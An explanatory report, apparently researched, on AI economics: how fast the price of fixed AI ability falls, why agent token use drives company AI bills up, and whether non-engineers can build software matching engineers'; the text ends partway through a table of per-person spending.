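# Whether AI will be cheap and reliable enough for business, and whether non-engineers can match engineers with it

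## The two claims and the assumptions behind them

Generative AI models are programs that produce text, images or computer code in response to requests in ordinary language. OpenAI, an American AI company, released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and businesses have since used such models to answer customers, review contracts, analyse data and write software. Whether this is profitable depends on how much the work costs and how much of it is correct. Because these models can write code, they might also let people who never learned to program build software.

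Two predictions are common. The affordability claim is that AI's growing abilities will reach businesses at prices they can afford, with few enough errors that they can rely on it. The parity claim is that non-engineers will use AI to make software as good as engineers make. An engineer here is a person trained and employed to build and maintain software. A non-engineer is a person who has no formal coding skill and whose job is not software.

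### The claims in their makers' words

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a well-known version of the affordability claim in *Three Observations*, a short essay on the economics of AI published in February 2025. He wrote that the cost of using a given level of AI "falls about 10x every 12 months" and that lower prices lead to much more use. He compared this with Moore's law, the long-running improvement in computer chips, which he put at a doubling every 18 months. That July, Fortune (2025) quoted him as saying that the industry seemed about to deliver "intelligence too cheap to meter". The phrase comes from the energy industry, and Altman conceded that it "didn't quite work" there, in remarks carried by Windows Central's *Sam Altman wants to turn AI into a utility*.

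Neither statement deals with errors. In OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), chief financial officer Sarah Friar came closer to the whole claim. She wrote that customers want a support issue resolved or a contract reviewed, so the right measure is "the cost of a successful outcome", including time, retries, oversight and errors. By that measure, an expensive model can cost less overall if it gets the work right.

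The parity claim comes mostly from companies that sell coding tools to non-engineers, and its wording varies. In February 2025 Lovable, a Swedish company whose product builds applications from a typed conversation, told founders that they could launch without hiring a development team (Stephane, 2025, *Announcing $15m added funding to build the last piece of software*). In December Lovable (2025) described its purpose as "to empower the 99%" who have ideas but lack technical skills. That month Fortune (2025) quoted Lovable's chief executive, Anton Osika, as saying that explaining an arbitrary software problem to Lovable and having it solved was "becoming a universal reality". Anthropic, which makes the Claude models Lovable relied on, described the other 99% in a customer story as building "production-ready applications", meaning software fit for real users and data. Amjad Masad, who runs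 the competing company Replit, said more bluntly in Platformer's *Replit’s CEO on building a company that can run itself*, "You don't need to code anymore."

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) presents a more careful version of the claim. It suggests that AI is making a coding background less relevant to successful programming, while knowledge of the problem still matters. This falls short of saying that anyone can do an engineer's job. It also differs from the modest claim that anyone can now make a small program for personal use, which even critics of the sellers accept.

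### Tokens, models and prices

The AI in question is mostly a large language model, a program that continues a text by predicting what comes next. The programmer Simon Willison explains in *How coding agents work* that software first turns the text into tokens, numbered fragments that average about three quarters of an English word. Sellers charge by the token, usually with one price for input, the text a model reads, and a higher one for output, the text it writes. After a price cut in July 2026, OpenAI charged $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens for its model GPT-5.6 Luna. Its GPT-5.6 Terra cost ten times as much for both.

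The text a user types is often a small part of the bill. A model retains nothing between requests, so the software around it resends the entire conversation each time. Suppose each exchange adds 2,000 tokens. After 50 exchanges the conversation is 100,000 tokens long, but the model has read 2,000 + 4,000 + … + 100,000, or about 2.5 million. At the prices above, that reading costs about 50 cents on Luna and $5 on Terra. Sellers charge less for text the model has recently processed, but many models now also "reason", writing out long working before they answer, which uses more tokens.

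A frontier model is one of the most capable models available at a given time. GPT-4 was one in early 2023 but is far from one now. An open-weight model is one whose files anyone may download and run, so many sellers can offer it. The Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba are an example. The developer of a closed model decides who may sell access to it and on what terms.

Altman's claim is about the lowest price at which some model reaches a given score or does a given task, which we can call the fixed-ability price. This price can fall even if every existing model keeps its old price, because a new, cheaper model may reach a score that only an expensive one reached before. The fixed-ability price is different from the price per token of a particular product, but *Three Observations* switches between the two. Its general statement is about a given level of AI, while its example is a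 150-fold drop in the price per token from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, a later model.

A coding agent is an AI system that reads files, writes code, runs it and corrects it over many steps from one instruction. Willison's *What is agentic engineering?* defines agents as software that runs "tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A controlling program sends the user's goal to the model with a list of available tools, such as tools for opening files or running commands. The model replies with a request to use a tool, the controlling program carries it out and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the agent meets the goal or stops without meeting it. Running the code is the important part because an error message gives the model something to correct.

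### From code to release

Engineers usually change software in a series of steps, rather than writing a program and handing it over. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) describes these steps. A project's files sit in a repository, a shared store that keeps every earlier version. Suppose a customer reports that an online shop charges for delivery twice. Someone records the fault as an issue, and the team agrees on what to change and assigns an engineer. The engineer opens a branch, a separate copy of the code where mistakes can't affect anyone else's work, and saves the repair there as one or more commits. A commit is a bundle of related changes, with a short description, that the team can reverse later.

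The engineer then submits a pull request, a proposal to bring the change into the main program. Colleagues review the code, ask for changes and merge it once they are satisfied. The team later packages the main program as a release, a numbered version for users with a list of changes. So code can be written but not yet reviewed, or reviewed long before it reaches a user.

AI tools have entered this sequence at different points. Demirer and his co-authors distinguish three kinds: autocomplete, which suggests code as the engineer types; agents that work alongside the engineer; and agents that work on an assignment unattended. An unattended agent can produce a whole pull request, which a person still has to review before merging. Someone also has to work out what code to write before writing it. Willison thinks the craft has always been in this step, because any problem has dozens of possible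 solutions with different drawbacks.

"Vibe coding" means leaving most of this out. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined the term in February 2025 for a way of working in which one gives in to the vibes and forgets "that the code even exists". He accepted every change without reading it, pasted error messages back in without comment and, when a fault persisted, asked for random changes until it went away. He thought this "not too bad for throwaway weekend projects". The term soon spread to any programming with AI. In *Vibe Coding* (2026), the software writer Martin Fowler objects to the wider use because many professionals now have AI write all their code but still review it and care about its structure. He calls that agentic programming, and Willison calls it agentic engineering.

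Karpathy now makes a similar distinction. Dubach's *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* quotes him describing vibe coding as "raising the floor for everyone" and agentic engineering as maintaining the quality standard of professional software. Masad dislikes the term "vibe coding" because the word "coding" puts off the people he wants as customers. The narrow sense is worth keeping because engineers can choose whether to vibe code, while non-engineers who cannot read code have little choice.

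### What the affordability claim assumes

The affordability claim rests on four premises, and each can fail while the others hold.

(A1) *The price of a fixed level of ability keeps falling.* This assumption extends Altman's observation into the future. Friar's proposed mechanism is a cycle in which better models help engineers cut the cost of running the models, the savings lower prices, and revenue from wider use pays for the next round. A sceptic can accept the past decline, which researchers have measured in several ways, but doubt that the easy savings will last.

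(A2) *The fall reaches the buyer's bill.* A bill is price times quantity, so if the price per token halves but an agent uses four times as many tokens on a job, the job costs twice as much. Buyers also move to newer models, which can offset the fall in prices that Altman describes. He also holds that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, so each equal step up in intelligence multiplies the resources by the same factor. If that factor is ten, and the price of any fixed level of intelligence also falls tenfold a year, a business that moves up one step every year gets a better model each time but pays the same as before.

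(A3) *Sellers can sustain their prices.* A company may sell below cost for a while to win customers, and a shortage of computing power may push prices up. Open-weight models give buyers some protection, since a seller who raises the price of one can lose customers to another seller of the same model. But this does little for a business whose work needs a closed frontier model, and someone has to keep paying to train new open-weight models.

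(A4) *The work is right often enough that checking and repair do not consume the saving.* If a task uses 50 cents of tokens and ten minutes of checking by an employee who costs $60 an hour, it costs $10.50 in total. A tenfold fall in token prices reduces that to $10.05. After that, only fewer errors, or errors that are easier to spot, will save much. What matters to a business is therefore the cost per accepted task, which is everything spent on AI, checking and repair, divided by the number of results good enough to use. Reliability has several parts, including how often a system is right and how bad its mistakes are, and lower prices don't guarantee any of them.

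### What the parity claim assumes

Three premises stand behind the parity claim.

(B1) *Engineers with the same tools do not pull far ahead.* AI tools may also make engineers more productive, which would raise the standard that non-engineers have to match. The venture capital firm Creandum, an investor in Lovable, promises that anyone can create professional software without coding knowledge, and in the same sentence that technical users can build applications "20x faster than traditional methods". If both promises came true, non-engineers might match the engineers of a few years ago but still trail those of today. A defender of B1 would say that the engineer's advantage shrinks as agents take over more of the work, because coding skill cannot add much to code that needs no correction. The opposing view is that people who know what to ask for gain more from a stronger tool.

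(B2) *AI-written code has the qualities of professional work.* A program can work in a demonstration and still fail on unusual input, expose private data or become too tangled to change safely. Fowler names maintainability, correctness and security as the usual problems in vibe-coded software, and would limit its use to its author and a few people who accept the risks. Masad thinks these problems are temporary at worst. "Any problem AI could create, AI could solve", he says, for example with a second agent that looks for security flaws, and he already considers maintenance "no longer an issue". They disagree more about whether additional AI can catch such mistakes without an engineer's supervision than about whether AI makes them.

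(B3) *Someone who cannot code can say what is needed and tell whether the result is right.* The best case for this premise starts from domain expertise, meaning knowledge of the problem the software is meant to solve rather than of programming. Anthropic gives the example of an accountant who has never used the programming language Python. She can tell an agent exactly which rules a script must enforce when it reconciles accounts, and she notices when it mishandles an unusual month-end case. An engineer without accounting knowledge might miss both the rules and the error.

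However, she can judge only what she can see. She will notice a wrong total, but she may not notice that the script lets anyone who finds the right web address open the company's ledger, and she may not know to ask. How much this matters depends on B2. If AI-written code were always secure and well built, she would need to judge only the accounting. The more often it falls short, the more problems she has to detect without training. She could hire an engineer to review the program, but the engineer's time would add to the cost per accepted task, so the parity claim would also depend on premise A4.

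### Three meanings of "match engineers"

Suppose a hospital administrator uses a coding agent to build a working program that schedules nurses' shifts. Whether she has matched an engineer depends on how the two are compared.

One can compare her program with what an engineer would have written without AI. This is the natural comparison for an organisation whose engineers are busy or which has none, and it does not depend on B1. Osika's favourite stories make this comparison. He told Fortune that people at the consulting firm McKinsey used Lovable to build in a few hours what they had waited four to six months for an internal development team to deliver, though those people were themselves engineers. The comparison is becoming less useful in practice, however, as fewer professionals work without AI.

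A hospital deciding whether to hire an engineer would ask instead what that engineer could do with the same agent. This is a much harder standard, and the administrator can meet it only if all three premises hold. She might match an engineer working without the agent but still be much slower than one working with it, or leave many more faults in the program. Anyone who expects AI to make engineers' skills worthless is making this comparison, whether or not they say so.

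Another test would leave out the administrator and give the agent only a one-line request for a shift scheduler. If the agent does as well alone as it did with her, her knowledge of the wards added nothing, and any parity with engineers comes from the agent. Otherwise, the difference between the two results measures her contribution, which could be negative, since a confident user can steer an agent wrong. Masad's picture of the near future is close to this case. An agent collects users' requests and maintains the software, and the owner swipes left or right on each proposed feature.

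## How fast the price of a given level of AI ability falls

Premise A1 is that the price of a fixed level of AI ability keeps falling. Researchers who have measured how this price changed over the past few years agree that it fell, but their estimates range from less than twofold to more than a thousandfold a year. Much of the disagreement arises because they measure different prices.

### Three prices that can move apart

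Besides the price per token and the fixed-ability price, researchers measure the price of running a model on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks used to compare models. This price covers all the tokens the model reads and writes during the run. Running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Intelligence Index, a set of nine benchmarks, cost $3,013, according to *GPT-6 Astra (max)*, a page by Artificial Analysis, the testing company that runs the index.

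OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra at the start of September 2026 at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, 2.5 times the price of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that a coding task still cost about the same on either model, because Astra used a third of the tokens, and that Astra scored two points higher. On the broader Intelligence Index, Astra also used fewer tokens, but not few enough to offset the higher price, and its score was no better. The price of a fixed level of ability did not rise, because anyone content with the old score could keep using GPT-5.6 Sol.

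Later that month, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol, which scored one point below Astra but cost $0.72 per task, compared with Astra's $3.26, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026). Its listed input and output prices were the same as those of GPT-6 Sol, the model it replaced, but it cost 31% less per task. In November, GPT-6.2 Sol matched Astra's score at about 15% of the cost per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

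That last comparison overstates how fast the price fell for a careful buyer, who would already have moved from Astra to GPT-6.1 Sol. If Astra still cost $3.26 per task in November, 15% of that is about 49 cents, which is a third less than the 72 cents of seven weeks earlier and still a very fast decline.

### Where the savings come from

Better chips are the most familiar reason the price falls. According to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI, the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 1.49 times as much performance each year since 2023. Performance per dollar barely moved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers shifted to Blackwell, a newer generation of Nvidia chips.

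Sellers also get more out of each chip by batching, or handling many customers' requests at once. To produce a token, a chip has to fetch the model's parameters, the numbers learned in training, from memory. One fetch can serve a whole batch, so the cost per customer falls as the batch grows. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, notes that the cost of an extra token falls as batches get larger and chips get busier, until the hardware runs out of capacity.

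Lower-precision arithmetic shrinks a model's parameters. A parameter stored as an 8-bit whole number takes a quarter of the memory of one stored in 32 bits, so the chip fetches less data and calculates faster, usually with a small loss of accuracy. In speculative decoding, a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them together. The large model skips ahead if the guesses are right and produces the tokens itself if they are wrong. Work-Bench's *Some fascinating data points on the economics of inference*, an investor's explainer, describes both techniques.

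A mixture-of-experts model goes further and leaves most of its parameters unused at any one time. Its designers divide the parameters into groups, called experts, and a small router inside the model picks a few groups for each token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, which Du counts as an 18-fold cut in computation. The model must still keep all 671 billion in memory, so the design suits sellers with enough traffic to keep a large machine busy.

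Developers can also train a small model to imitate the answers of a large one, a method called distillation. This builds on the expensive training already done to make the large model's answers good. The small model rarely matches the large one on every task, but it may come close on the tasks a particular customer needs, at a fraction of the running cost.

Competition lowers prices without lowering costs. Du finds a break in the price trend in May 2024, when OpenAI's GPT-4o cut the price of GPT-4-level performance from $30 to $5 per million input tokens and DeepSeek entered the market at 14 cents. OpenAI followed with GPT-4o mini at 15 cents. Du reads the break as the start of a price war, but his test uses only 60 price points, and cheaper model designs arrived in the same months. The effects of competition and cheaper designs are hard to separate without a group of models whose prices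 competition has already pushed close to cost.

### The MIT estimate

Open-weight models are such a group, and *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) uses them to separate technical progress from shrinking profit margins. The researchers, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), collected old copies of Artificial Analysis' price pages from the Internet Archive, covering April 2024 to November 2025, and took the lowest price for each model. They got each model's benchmark scores and the number of tokens it had used from Epoch AI's records, then multiplied tokens by prices to calculate the cost of each run.

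They did this for three benchmarks. GPQA Diamond is a multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology at PhD level. OTIS Mock AIME consists of competition mathematics problems. SWE-bench Verified asks a model to repair faults in real programs. For each one they fitted the equation

log(price of run) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time

where logit(s) = ln(s / (1 − s)). The logit stretches the scale near the top, where points are harder to win: moving from 90% to 95% counts for almost four times as much as moving from 50% to 55%. The coefficient β₂ is the one that matters here. It gives the yearly change in the log price once the equation has allowed for differences in score, so a β₂ of −1.61 would mean a fivefold fall each year, since e^1.61 is about 5.

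The main sample contains only best-value models, so it excludes any model that scored lower and cost more than an earlier one. The table gives the factor by which the price fell each year (a factor below 1 means it rose), with 90% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Benchmark | Best-value models | All models | Best-value open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3 (2.4–11.5) | 3.8 (2.1–6.8) | 4.6 (2.2–9.6) |
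| OTIS Mock AIME (mathematics) | 11.7 (5.3–25.9) | 7.0 (3.7–13.2) | 4.7 (1.9–11.3) |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 4.7 (0.7–32.2) | 1.6 (0.4–6.9) | too few models |

Gundlach and colleagues summarise the first column as a price fall of 5 to 10 times a year. The fall is slower when all models are counted, by nearly half on a rough combination of the science and mathematics tests. The researchers suspect this is because developers build many models for speed or for abilities these tests don't measure, so they doubt that it shows slower progress overall. The slower figure is still useful to a business because it is closer to what a buyer experiences without searching the market for the cheapest adequate model.

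To isolate technical progress, they took the fall in price for open-weight models and removed the part due to cheaper hardware, estimated at 30% a year. They attribute the remaining fall, about threefold a year on both science and mathematics, to algorithms, a broad category that includes mixture-of-experts designs, distillation and better training data. For science, multiplying 3.2 from algorithms by 1.43 from hardware gives the 4.6 for open-weight models, and a further factor of 1.15 from shrinking margins gives 5.3. For mathematics the last factor is about 2.5, so competition seems to have lowered prices far more there.

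This split depends on open-weight models selling for little more than they cost to run. Competition among sellers of the same model should keep prices close to that cost, as *Observations about LLM inference pricing* argues, unless the cheapest sellers are losing money. The threefold figure also comes only from the best-value models. Across all open-weight models, the price of a given science score fell just 1.2-fold a year before any adjustment for hardware, and the uncertainty interval includes no fall.

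When the researchers grouped models by science score and fitted each group separately, the price fell 31-fold a year for the highest-scoring group and only 1.7-fold for the lowest. The coding estimate, a 4.7-fold yearly fall, is close to the one for science but much less certain than the other two results. It is based on 13 price points, and its interval runs from a rise in price to a 32-fold yearly fall, so the data are also consistent with no progress at all.

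### Why other estimates are so much higher or lower

*LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks*, a 2025 study by Epoch AI, gives much higher figures. For each of six benchmarks, the researchers took a well-known model's score as a threshold, found the cheaper models that later reached it, and fitted a line through their prices per token. The price fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the threshold. For GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond, it fell by a factor of 40 a year. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023, and by December 2024 Microsoft's Phi 4 beat its score at 12 cents per million.

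The fastest price fall in Epoch AI's data is for matching GPT-4o's score on the same exam, based on four models from a seven-month span. GPT-4o cost $7.50 per million tokens in May 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed at $6.00, Gemini 1.5 Pro at $2.19 and Phi 4 at $0.12. That is a 62-fold fall. The annual rate of about 900-fold assumes that the price would have kept falling at the same pace for another five months. Epoch AI warned at the time that the fastest falls were recent and might not persist.

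Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons for their lower numbers. They priced whole benchmark runs, which counts the extra tokens that newer reasoning models use, while Epoch AI priced single tokens. They started in April 2024, after the first price cuts, which may have been unusually steep. And they had almost ten times as many models per benchmark, so a single cheap release had less effect on the trend line.

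Epoch AI's newer estimate also uses the cost of running the test. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) report the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. It fell 7- to 10-fold a year on games and 16- to 19-fold on mathematics.

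Roodman and Bye also found that the price of a given level of ability falls more slowly the longer that level has been available. The cost of achieving a score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year just after a model first reaches it, and 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that a company can briefly charge a premium for a new ability, until competitors catch up. This would help explain the MIT result by score band, since the highest scores were also the newest. The slowdown also means that any average rate depends on how many new levels the researcher includes.

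The price of reaching a given score on a single benchmark can fall much faster than the average, because it drops suddenly when a cheaper model comes out. In Roodman and Bye's example, scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond cost 30 cents a question with a model in OpenAI's o3 series in January 2025 and $0.0004 with GPT-5.6 Luna just under 18 months later. That 725-fold drop is about 80-fold a year, six times their average. Cheaper tokens can't explain all of it, so Luna must also have used far fewer of them. At Luna's price of $1.20 per million output tokens, $0.0004 buys at most 330 tokens. If the o3 model had used as few, 30 cents a question would imply a price of about $900 per million tokens, far more than OpenAI charged for it.

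On other benchmarks, the cost of a given score stays flat for long periods. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it changed little between 2025 and 2026 and then dropped sharply in mid-2026. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) reports this from Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026), the full report behind the 13-fold figure. A study would therefore have found almost no decline if it ended in the spring of 2026, but a steep one if it ended that summer.

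Estimates for coding vary even more. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, uses two coding benchmarks, WeirdML and Aider Polyglot. Three standard ways of fitting a line to the Aider Polyglot data show the price of a given score halving every 2.4, 1.4 or 1.0 months, which means yearly falls of about 30-fold, 370-fold or 3,200-fold. In Epoch AI's 2025 data, the price of matching GPT-4 on HumanEval, a test of writing short functions, fell from $37.50 to 10 cents per million tokens in 16 months. The evidence from self-contained exercises therefore suggests a very fast fall, but there is too little data on SWE-bench Verified, the closest of these tests to an engineer's work, to show one there.

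At the other extreme, *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds that the price of a given level of ability fell only about 40%, or 1.7-fold, a year between January 2025 and July 2026 (95% interval: 10% to 59%). Zhu, of the Oxford Internet Institute, built the kind of index that statistical agencies use for computers. He estimated each model's ability from 4,605 benchmark scores, then used 21,024 list prices to calculate how the price per token changed each month at constant ability. All of the decline came from new models that offered more for a similar price. After release, the prices of individual models fell only about 7% a year.

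Du's prices, which are not adjusted for ability, show a similar pattern. The price per token halved about every 1.1 years for the cheapest class of models and every 1.55 years for the middle class, though individual prices vary widely around both trends. Flagship prices showed almost no trend.

Zhu's figure is lower partly because it describes the whole range of models on sale, whereas the other studies track the cheapest. That can't be the only reason, because the price per token of the cheapest model above a fixed level of ability still fell only 1.6- to 2.3-fold a year in Zhu's data. His index also leaves out savings from using fewer tokens, which mattered a lot in the Luna example. He tried to measure the price per completed task, but the results were too uncertain to show whether it rose or fell. He had only one token count per model, from the summer of 2026, and his data covered 14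 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier. His study therefore doesn't refute the 13-fold estimate, but it does show that a buyer who looks only at price lists will see a much smaller decline.

### What the rates mean for a $1,000 job

Suppose a business pays $1,000 today for the tokens to sort a year's worth of customer emails. It never needs better quality and always switches to the cheapest model that can do the job.

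| Yearly fall | What the rate describes | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.49-fold | better chips alone | $671 | $450 |
| 1.7-fold | list price per token at constant ability | $600 | $360 |
| 5-fold | lower MIT figure | $200 | $40 |
| 10-fold | upper MIT figure | $100 | $10 |
| 13-fold | Epoch AI's 2026 average | $77 | $6 |

Whether the price falls 10-fold or 13-fold a year changes this business's cost after two years by only $4, but whether the rate is nearer 2-fold or 5-fold changes it by several hundred dollars. If models that can sort the emails have already been around for two years, Roodman and Bye's later rate of 4.7-fold is a better guide than their average, and it gives a cost of about $45.

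### Whether the fall will continue

Optimists can point out that the price decline has several causes, so it need not stop when one of them runs out. A new decline also begins whenever a developer reaches a new level of ability, and prices fall fastest soon afterwards. As long as frontier models keep improving, there will be new, expensive abilities whose prices can fall. Competitors have followed quickly so far. According to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open-weight models that run on a consumer's own graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less on several measures.

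Hardware may also be improving faster than the usual figures suggest. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarises a November 2026 estimate that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, against 2.6-fold for raw computing power. The estimate accounts for memory and for communication between chips, which limit how fast a model can produce tokens. Both figures are totals for all chips, so some of the growth comes from companies buying more chips, but the gap between the figures suggests that newer chips are better at running agents than their arithmetic speed implies.

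The fall in price could also slow down. If chips improve 1.49-fold a year, a 10-fold annual fall in price requires everything else to contribute a factor of 6.7 every year, more than twice the threefold gain that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to algorithms. Some of the other savings are hard to repeat. Switching from 32-bit to 8-bit numbers cuts memory use to a quarter, but a seller cannot make such a cut many more times, and competition can remove a profit margin only once. If algorithms improve threefold a year, chips improve 1.49-fold, and margins cannot shrink further, the price would fall about 4.5-fold a year. That is close to the rate Roodman and Bye find for abilities two years old, and it would bring the $1,000 job down to about $50 in two years.

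Zhu's index did not fall between January and July 2026, which is some direct evidence of a pause. But half of the decline over his whole period came in two months, February and September 2025, when cheap new models arrived. Because the index falls in such large steps, seven flat months are weak evidence that the decline has ended. His data also stop before September 2026, when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol at half the token price of GPT-5.6 Sol.

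The other doubt is whether a benchmark score represents the same ability over time. Developers may train a model on test questions, deliberately or not, and a cheap model can then match an expensive one's score without doing equally good work. Zhu found signs consistent with such training in six of the nine main benchmarks he could check. Leaving those six out hardly changed the ranking of models, but it reduced the estimated price decline, from 59% to 32% a year under one of his methods. A further problem with GPQA Diamond, which both Epoch AI and the MIT group rely on, is that many models now score near the top, so Artificial Analysis (2026) removed it from the Intelligence Index in September.

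High scores may not carry over to a company's own work. In November 2026 Epoch AI gave six models, including the two that led its own index of abilities, tasks from its staff's everyday work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Such work has no fixed-ability price yet, because no one sells a model that can do it. The rates above apply to jobs that some model already does well enough, and for those it is safer to budget for a price fall of about 4 to 5-fold a year than 13-fold.

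## Why companies' AI bills rise while prices fall

The business that sorts its emails with AI gets the full benefit of falling prices because it keeps doing the same job to the same standard. Most heavy users instead give AI more jobs and harder ones, and many switch to a better model as soon as it appears. Premise A2 is that falling prices lower the buyer's bill, but whether they do depends on how fast use grows.

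### The arithmetic of a bill

A company's AI bill is the product of three numbers:

bill = price per token × tokens per task × number of tasks

If the price per token falls to a tenth while a company uses twenty times as many tokens, its bill doubles. This could happen if agents use five times as many tokens on each task and employees give them four times as many tasks.

Use has grown faster than prices have fallen in some places. OpenAI reports that between November 2025 and June 2026 the median active user's token output rose 56-fold in its own research department, 32-fold in customer support, 27-fold in engineering and 13-fold in legal. If the price per token fell tenfold a year, it would fall less than fourfold in those seven months, and the legal department's bill at that price would still more than triple. Constantin (2026) reports in *Tokenminimizing* that agents that call a model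 over and over tripled companies' AI bills even as token prices collapsed.

### Why agents use so many tokens

An agent makes a new request to the model at every step, and each request carries the whole history, including the files the agent has opened and the result of every command it has run. Suppose a coding agent starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions and code, and each step adds 2,000 more. The model reads 20,000 tokens at the first step, 22,000 at the second and 118,000 at the fiftieth. Over 50 steps it reads

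50 × 20,000 + 2,000 × (0 + 1 + … + 49) = 1,000,000 + 2,450,000 = 3,450,000 tokens.

At an illustrative price of $5 per million input tokens, that costs about $17. Sellers reduce the cost by caching, which means storing the results of processing a text and charging less when the same text is sent again. Gundlach and colleagues put the price of cached tokens at about a tenth of the normal price. In this example, the 118,000 new tokens cost 59 cents and the 3,332,000 repeated tokens cost $1.67 at the cached price, for a total of $2.26. The table repeats the calculation with prices OpenAI listed in 2026, assuming the same discount for each model.

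| Input price per million tokens | 50 steps, no discount | 50 steps, repeats at a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| $5 (illustrative) | $17.25 | $2.26 |
| $10 (GPT-6 Astra) | $34.50 | $4.51 |
| $2 (GPT-5.6 Terra) | $6.90 | $0.90 |
| $0.20 (GPT-5.6 Luna) | $0.69 | $0.09 |

The tokens the model writes usually add less to the bill. If it writes 500 of the 2,000 tokens at each step, that comes to 25,000 in all, which cost $1.25 at Astra's output price of $50 per million.

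Caching can fail if the controlling program changes something early in the history, because the seller then has to reprocess everything after that point. For *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, Gergely interviewed people at 15 companies about their token spending. The founder of one company, which has about 700 employees, said an employee had spent around $10,000 in a week because of a caching mistake.

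Long jobs are disproportionately expensive. An agent that takes 100 steps reads 11.9 million tokens, almost three and a half times as many as one that takes 50, because later steps have more history to reread. So when a company moves from short requests to jobs that take an agent several hours, its tokens per task grow faster than the number of steps.

### Why better models cost more to run

Gundlach and colleagues also estimated the cost to a buyer who always uses the best model. Across their three benchmarks, the cost of running whichever model held the record at the time rose 3- to 18-fold a year, while the price of a fixed score fell 5- to 10-fold. The exact rates are uncertain because each benchmark had only five to seven record-setting models.

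Both findings can be true. In the researchers' illustration, the price of computation falls tenfold, but the next 1% of performance takes a hundred times as much computation, so setting a new record costs ten times as much as before. At the lower of each pair of rates, a $1,000 job that needs a frontier model today would cost $40 after two years if the business kept to the same quality, but $9,000 if it switched to each new record-holding model.

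AI's progress depends more on this extra spending in some subjects than in others. On GPQA Diamond, the science exam, scores improve only about half as fast at a fixed cost of running the test. Fixing the cost slows improvement much less on the mathematics and coding tests, by 14% and 12%. A model that cost 10 cents to run on the mathematics test did about as well as a $1 model had done three months earlier.

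The philosopher Toby Ord and others argue that harder tasks need ever more computing power, so AI may become able to do a job long before it can do it at a sensible price. In an extreme example from 2024, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task running a version of its o3 model on ARC-AGI, a puzzle benchmark. But in Epoch AI's price data, the cost of a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it. On that evidence the high price is temporary, and a business that can wait a year avoids most of it. Ord's argument matters more for a business that cannot wait, perhaps because its competitors already use the newest model, and for work that only the newest model can do.

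### Budgets that ran out in 2026

Uber is the best-documented case of a company that underestimated its AI bill. In April 2026 its chief technology officer told the news site The Information that Uber had already used up its AI budget for the year. Uber then limited each employee to $1,500 of tokens a month for each coding agent, according to Bloomberg Law's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026), so someone who uses two agents can spend $3,000. Employees can ask permission to exceed the limit, according to Lung's *Uber caps staff use of AI coding tools after blowing its budget* (2026). Part of the problem was the forecast, since Uber would have set the budget in 2025, before anyone could have known how popular coding agents were about to become (Willison, 2026).

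Other companies had encouraged heavy use. "Tokenmaxxing", fashionable in early 2026, meant using as many tokens as possible, on the theory that the best employees used the most. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips that AI runs on, said that "if your $500K engineer isn't burning $250K in tokens, something is wrong". Amazon and Meta ranked their heaviest users on leaderboards. According to the Chinese news report *Token狂欢退潮后的企业现实*, Meta's employees used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, and some set agents to hours of pointless research to climb the ranking.

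The fashion was over by the summer. In June, Constantin reported that Amazon had scrapped its leaderboard and that AT&T, Meta, Uber and Walmart were limiting use. In ABC News' *AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades as workplaces look to cut tech spending* (2026), a consultant at Bain & Company said that token costs at the large businesses her firm advises had been "doubling, almost every other month". A bill that doubled every two months would grow 64-fold in a year. She also gave the example of spending $200 a month on each of 20,000 developers, which adds up to $4 million a month that no manager had planned for.

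The cuts continued in October, when Apple reduced the daily allowance of some engineers from $300 to $200, according to Blake (2026), in *AI Spending Cuts Hit Apple and Big Tech Engineers*. That month Kelly (2026), in *‘AI’s price tag is starting to shape its path through the enterprise’*, reported a survey in which 89% of organisations had scaled back or redesigned their AI plans during the year because of token costs. The figure is weak evidence that companies bought less AI, since one that redesigned its plans may still have bought more than the year before. Cloudera, which ran the survey, sells data and AI software to the kind of organisation it surveyed.

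### What one person's AI use costs

The stories about overspending come from an unusual group of companies. SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, talked to more than 50 businesses and concluded that the press had greatly exaggerated the problem. 龙 gives some of the figures behind this view, including data from Ramp, an American corporate card provider that can see what its customers buy. The table converts these and other amounts to yearly spending per person.

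| Who | AI spending per person per year |
|---|---|
| Median Ramp customer, per employee | $136 |
| Typical developer using Anthropic's Claude Code | $1,800–3,000 |
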